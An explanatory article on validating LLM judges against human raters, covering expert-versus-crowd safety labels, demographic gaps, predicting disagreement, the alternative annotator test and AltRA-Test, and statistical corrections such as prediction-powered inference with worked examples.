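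A judge that always matched the crowd's majority would still have disagreed with the trust and safety specialists' label in 34% of the same 350 conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* analyses these differences and argues that the people who define safety and the people who judge it may reach different conclusions. The expert label is the better reference for checking whether a chatbot follows a company's rules, and the crowd's ratings are better for finding out how users would react.

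High agreement with the majority label can also hide poor agreement with a smaller group. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one group and 20 to another, and the two groups disagree on 30% of items. A judge that always sides with the larger group matches the majority label every time but agrees with the smaller group on only 70% of items.

DICES provides weak evidence on whether this happens. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's agreement with ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out meaningful differences. In a later replacement test, *AltRA-Test*, four LLMs passed against the whole pool but only one passed in all 13 groups, although the failures were narrow. In the same paper, agreement between people was 0.14 to 0.25 within groups and 0.20 across the whole pool. People from the same group disagreed about safety nearly as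 much as people in general, so checking demographic groups won't reveal every minority view.

Occhipinti and colleagues found clearer differences with 23 open models, which rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. On average, the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closest to those of people with a college degree. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution of ratings for a text often came from one or two people. When the researchers checked whether groups with more raters per text had an unfair advantage, the order of the groups held for the instruction-trained models, but the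 gaps shrank.

In this study, telling the judge to answer as a member of the group often made this problem worse. When told to rate offensiveness as a Black person, the instruction-trained models moved further from Black raters' actual ratings. Black raters rated the comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that some groups take offence more easily. Similarly, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't predict which conversations White raters and raters of other races would judge differently.

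Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They argue that, under conditions they consider common, LLMs can estimate a group's overall opinion better than human raters can, including raters from the group. This is compatible with the other results because one person's rating is a noisy estimate of the group's average, so a model may come closer to that average even if it misunderstands how the group differs from others. Measuring that difference still requires ratings from the group.

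### Can a judge predict disagreement?

A judge would be more useful if it could identify items that divide people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict this disagreement on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. If a share p of people answer "yes", the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and highest when they split evenly. The researchers calculated the correlation between this variance and the variance each model predicted.

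The best LLM score ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the datasets. Some items had only four or five human ratings, so even perfect predictions would have scored below 1. But on four of the five datasets, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human ratings did better than any of the LLMs, so the LLMs missed differences that can be predicted.

How the model was asked made a large difference. Asking it what share of people would say "yes" nearly always predicted disagreement better than running it ten times and counting its answers. Repeated runs usually predicted the majority label better. A developer who wants to predict both may need two prompts.

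On the most divisive items, models trained to reason through problems with one checkable answer came closer to the human split than comparable ordinary models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that the reasoning models' answers were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that a judge can improve at finding the majority label without getting better at predicting disagreement.

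A simpler warning sign is a verdict that changes with the wording of the prompt. In Nakamura and colleagues' study of political texts, most models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt when people disagreed about the text.

### One label or all the ratings?

People who want a single label have good reasons. A website has to show or hide a comment, and an examiner has to pass or fail a student. A majority vote also removes many careless errors that would look like differences of opinion in the full distribution of ratings. If a question has a checkable answer or a written rule settles it, a 60–40 split usually means that many raters were wrong, and an LLM judge shouldn't try to reproduce the split.

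A majority label makes a 51–49 vote look the same as a 99–1 vote. It can also leave out a group that understands an insult better than most raters do. Recording the full distribution of ratings doesn't automatically protect that group, because a company can collect every rating and still act on whatever most people say, which gives the minority no more influence than before.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can keep all the ratings and still make one decision. Guerdan and colleagues do this with a threshold, such as hiding a comment if at least half of people would accept the label "toxic". The right threshold depends on how much harm comes from wrongly hiding a comment and from wrongly showing one. A site for children might hide a comment if at least 20% of people would accept the label, while a forum for political debate might require 50%. If 30% would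 accept it, the children's site would hide the comment and the forum would show it. Researchers who kept only the majority label couldn't test how well a judge would do on the children's site.

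## When is replacing human raters with an LLM justified?

Replacing human raters is easiest to justify when, on a sample of the items, the LLM judge agrees with careful raters about as well as another careful rater would. Researchers can test this statistically, but they first have to decide how much worse than a human rater the judge is allowed to be. If they need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, they can use a small set of human ratings to correct the judge's estimate.

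A non-inferiority test suits this decision, unlike an ordinary significance test. The LLM judge passes only if the data show that it is at most slightly worse than a human rater, within a margin that the researchers set in advance. With an ordinary test, a small study can find "no significant difference" between a poor judge and a person because it has too few items.

### The alternative annotator test

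Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into such a test. They recommend at least three people, and the procedure has six steps:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, measure how well that person's rating matches the ratings of the remaining people, and do the same for the LLM's rating. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
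3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share. The LLM "beats" the person if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
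6. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. All three agree on 70 answers, and the LLM disagrees with them on 6 of those. On the other 30, two people outvote the third. A is outvoted 5 times, B 10 times and C 15 times, and the LLM's label matches the majority's in 3, 8 and 12 of those cases, respectively.

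When A is held out and compared with the LLM, A matches B and C better on the 6 answers where the LLM disagrees with all the human raters. The LLM matches B and C better on the 3 answers where it agrees with them but A does not. A and the LLM match B and C equally well on the other 91 answers.

| Person set aside | Person did better | LLM did better | Tie | LLM at least as good | Person at least as good | LLM wins if ε = 0.10 | LLM wins if ε = 0.05 |
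|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 91 | 94% | 97% | Yes | No |
| B | 6 | 8 | 86 | 94% | 92% | Yes | No |
| C | 6 | 12 | 82 | 94% | 88% | Yes | Yes |

The calculation for A is a t-test on the difference between the two shares, which is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.03:

t = (0.03 − ε) / 0.03

With a margin of 0.10, t is −2.3, which is significant, so the LLM "beats" A even though A matched the other people better. With a margin of 0.05, the LLM beats only C and fails the test, and with no margin it beats nobody.

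Some margin is necessary, because a judge exactly as good as a person would hardly ever pass without one. But there is no way to calculate how large it should be. On the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, nearly every LLM passed when the margin was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.20 for experts, mainly because replacing an expert with an LLM saves more money.

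This rule is questionable, because people often pay for experts when mistakes would have serious consequences. Suppose each of three experts does better than the LLM on 15 of 100 items and worse on only 5. With a margin of 0.20, the LLM still counts as beating all three. However, Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to choose a smaller margin if mistakes would be serious, and to require the LLM to beat more than half of the human raters.

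### Results on ten datasets

The researchers ran the test on ten datasets with six LLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Two of the LLMs couldn't process images, so the researchers tested only four on the two image tasks. The table shows how many passed with a simple prompt.

| What people rated | Raters | Margin | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars given in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
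| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| How two associated words are related | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate news | Skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
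| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 56 combinations, 25 passed. Adding four examples to the prompt let two LLMs pass on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset without a pass. The best-known claim that LLM judges match people comes from MT-Bench, but the lack of a pass there is weak evidence against them because the test used only 120 comparisons with about two ratings each. Setting one person aside usually left only one other to compare with.

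Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin images, every LLM passed for colour, but the LLMs did poorly on features such as an irregular border. A judge can therefore pass for a dataset as a whole without being good enough on every criterion.

Results on SummEval showed another weakness of the test. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, yet it had the highest average share of items on which it did at least as well as a person. On consistency, people gave 89% of summaries a 5, and Mistral was the only one of the six LLMs that gave top scores about as often. A judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading them would also do well on this criterion. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare ratings more weight and recommend testing each criterion separately.

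The test usually needed 50 to 100 items with a margin of 0.20, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.10. If only one expert is available, researchers can instead test whether the LLM or a non-expert comes closer to that expert's ratings. But an LLM can pass easily if the people it is compared with are careless, so researchers also have to report how much those people agree with each other.

### AltRA-Test

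The alternative annotator test needs people who have each rated many of the same items. Crowd workers often rate only a few, and many published datasets don't record who gave each rating. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026 by a team that includes the three authors of the older test, removes this requirement. It compares panels of ratings instead of individual people:

1. Draw items at random from the dataset until there are as many as in the original. The same item can come up more than once.
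2. For each item drawn, pick k human ratings at random, usually three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, for these human ratings.
4. On each item, replace one of the human ratings with the LLM's and calculate alpha again.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 several hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

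The margin depends on how much people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R)

R is the human alpha, so 1 − R is the disagreement among people. The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researchers will accept, and its recommended value is 0.1. That value was chosen for panels of three, so k_c is 3. Dividing by k shrinks the margin for larger panels, where a single rating has less influence.

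If three people have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed alpha must be reliably above 0.56. This requirement is less strict than it looks because, in a panel of two people and an LLM, one of the three pairs of ratings is still entirely human. If the LLM uses each category as often as people do, the mixed alpha is one third of the human alpha plus two thirds of the alpha between the LLM and a person. A mixed alpha of 0.56 therefore requires an alpha of 0.54 between the LLM and a person, compared with 0.60 between two people.

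The researchers checked whether the test makes the right decisions by simulating people and LLMs with known error rates. With 200 items and four categories, LLMs that were more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate LLMs passed 88% of the time. With yes-or-no labels, they passed 82% of the time, even with 200 items.

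The new test also passed more of the good LLMs than the alternative annotator test did when both tests had the same rate of wrong passes. This advantage generally held when the researchers varied the number of items and the distribution of labels and errors, but it shrank as the number of items grew.

The researchers also compared it with the Statistical Turing Test, which another team proposed in 2025. That test checks whether people and an LLM are interchangeable, so the LLM fails if it changes the panel's alpha by more than a set margin in either direction. An LLM that makes fewer mistakes than people can therefore fail because it raises agreement by more than the margin. The test is sensible if a study needs ratings that vary as much as human ratings do, but it makes little sense if the aim is to find the best available label.

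### Eighteen LLMs on twenty datasets

*AltRA-Test* also reports results for 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. Not every model could process every format, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 passed (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

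Eleven of the 18 LLMs were open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, which lowered the average. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17, and the best open model, Gemma-3-12B, on 8 of 17.

The dataset mattered even more than the model. Every judge passed the test on restaurant reviews, and none passed it on persuasive arguments, hate speech, image captions or the intensity of loneliness in texts. The judges failed even though people agreed unusually well on two of these four datasets. For loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, which left a margin of only 0.01, and the mixed alpha was at most 0.69 for every judge.

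Judges that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100. This average excludes the judges that failed with 300. In the simulations, about one good judge in eight failed with 100. A study can start with 100 items, but more items may change the result if a judge narrowly fails.

For pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers could compare the test's results with known correct answers. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people rarely make mistakes on this task, so the result doesn't show what happens when many of them are wrong.

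The two replacement tests often disagreed. On the nine datasets where both could be used, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Judges passed one test in 44 cases and the other in 42, so the kappa is only about 0.44. On a dataset of ironic comments, 9 of 11 judges passed the newer test and none passed the older one. Nobody knows which results were right, so a researcher who reports only one test may be reporting the more convenient result.

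### What a pass can hide

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement and replacing one unreliable rating with another changes very little. In one dataset of synthetic speech ratings, the human raters' alpha was 0.05, and all seven LLM judges passed with their best prompts. The test shows that these LLMs could replace the human raters, but the human ratings were nearly useless.

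In the simulations, LLMs that chose labels at random passed in 62–92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05, and in none when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The zero pass rate depends on the number of items. By the formula above, a random LLM that used each category as often as people did would pass with enough items whenever the human alpha was below about 0.13. The recommended minimum human alpha of 0.2 is therefore sensible, and five of the 20 datasets fell below it.

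The test can also miss that a judge matches a minority poorly, because it draws ratings from the whole pool. A group-wise variant runs the test separately on each group's ratings. Of the four judges that passed with the whole pool on the DICES safety ratings, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and narrowly.

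These narrow failures aren't strong evidence of bias against a group. If a judge had a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups, it would pass in all 13 only about half the time. Researchers who use the group-wise variant should decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough ratings from each.

A more basic limit of both replacement tests is that they treat agreement with people as evidence of quality, even when people share the same mistakes. In the earlier example, each person is right 70% of the time, but everyone gets the same 20 of every 100 items wrong. With two equally common labels, people's alpha is 0.65. Replacing one person with a perfect judge lowers it to 0.48, below the 0.615 needed to pass. A judge that makes the same shared mistakes and is no more accurate than a person leaves alpha at 0.65 and passes.

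In simulations with a milder shared bias, people and LLMs tended to choose the same wrong label but made mistakes on different items. Less accurate LLMs passed the test only 2% of the time. The test is therefore fairly safe when shared mistakes are scattered across items, but not when most people are wrong about the same items. Only a check against facts or better-informed raters can reveal that problem.

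### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An LLM judge that fails a replacement test can still be useful if researchers need an average rather than a reliable label for every item. They can measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have also rated, then use those errors to correct the average. For example, this can improve an estimate of how many students passed an exam, though it doesn't help a student whose exam the judge graded wrongly.

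One method uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways an answer can pass. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

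Solving for θ gives:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and people check a random 200, finding 140 correct and 60 wrong. The LLM judge passes 133 of the 140 correct answers, so its sensitivity is 95%, and fails 42 of the 60 wrong ones, so its specificity is 70%. It passes 77% of the other 9,800 answers. Adjusted for the judge's errors, the share of correct answers is (0.77 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 72.3%.

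The correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell good answers from bad ones, because the denominator is close to zero. Many of the lenient judges of programming feedback passed about 96% of valid feedback and failed about 25% of invalid feedback, which gives a denominator of 0.21. If 80% of a model's feedback is valid, such a judge passes 91.8% of it. If we measured the judge's specificity as 20% or 30% instead of 25%, the corrected estimate would be 74% or 84% instead of 80%.

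*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting several models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of both models' correct answers. It rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers but only 50% of the second's, because the second model's are more persuasive. The pass rates are 75.5% and 81.5%, a false gap of 6 points. If researchers apply the first model's error rates to both, the corrected figures are 70% and 79%, and the false gap grows to 9 points. Each model therefore needs its own sample of human ratings, unless there is good evidence that the judge has the same error rates for all of them.

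*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers submitted to Nature journals, applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumed that these error rates held across all 65,704 pairs.

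The judge was accurate, but its false-positive rate of 3.2% came from only three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. This uncertainty would matter a lot if few of the pairs were truly similar. The study was right to resample the error rates when calculating its confidence intervals, but resampling doesn't protect against error rates that differ between kinds of pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can let the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.

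### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the gap between people and the judge directly. It takes the judge's average score on the items nobody has checked and adds the average difference between the human and judge ratings on the checked ones:

estimate = average judge score + average of (human rating − judge score)

In the example, people accepted 140 of the 200 checked answers and the judge accepted 151. The average difference is −11/200, or −5.5 points, so the estimate is 77% minus 5.5 points, or 71.5%. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is very lenient, as long as the checked answers are a random sample and the human ratings are right.

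If the judge is poor, adding its scores can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a tuned version that avoids this by mixing the two estimates:

tuned estimate = λ × (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − λ) × (average human rating)

The best weight, λ, depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings, and is about 0.72 in the example. The table compares the methods on the same invented data.

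| Method | Share of correct answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 77.0% | ±0.8 points, ignoring its bias |
| 200 human ratings alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 72.3% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.5% | ±4.9 points |
| Tuned version | 71.1% | ±4.6 points |

An estimate from the judge alone looks extremely precise because the judge rated so many answers, but its margin of error accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's leniency. The sensitivity and specificity correction removes this bias but is no more precise here than using the checked answers alone. However, it works even if the share of correct answers differs between the checked answers and the rest, so researchers can deliberately collect more of the rarer kind. When the checked answers are a random sample, prediction-powered inference makes better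 use of them.

### How many human ratings can a judge save?

In the example, the tuned estimate is as precise as about 380 human ratings would be on their own. The judge has therefore nearly doubled the value of 200 ratings, and adding more judge ratings would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues proved that the value of the human ratings can grow by at most this factor:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge ratings, about 0.69 in the example, so the limit is 1.92. Even with millions of judge ratings, 200 human ratings could only give an estimate as precise as one from about 385 human ratings alone. For yes-or-no ratings and random samples, no unbiased method can exceed this limit without further assumptions about the items.

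Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct ratings at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the human ratings, because it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and measuring its mistakes takes roughly as much human work as measuring the model's.

The saving in human ratings is often much smaller, even when agreement is high. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of its correct answers and fails 70% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, but combining its ratings with 100 human ratings gives an estimate of the model's accuracy no more precise than 132 human ratings alone would give. A judge that passed a random 90% of the answers would still agree with people 82% of the time, and its pass rate would match the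 model's accuracy, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With yes-or-no judge ratings, the possible gain was less than twofold except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often far less. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models.

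Using the judge's labels without correction isn't a safe way around this limit. If GPT-4 and another model choose the same wrong answer to an MMLU question, GPT-4 marks that answer correct and marks a better model's right answer wrong. In a partly simulated test, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels badly distorted the ranking of stronger models, even though GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly.

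Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on savings rises from twofold to fourfold. This may be the case when the judge compares answers with a reliable reference or a precise list of criteria, or when a strong model grades a much cheaper one. Dividing items into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, but in the researchers' tests of leading models the gain rarely exceeded twofold.

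The same math applies to any inexpensive rater, including people. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model they are rating, adding thousands of their ratings to a small expert sample can help at most as much as doubling that sample.
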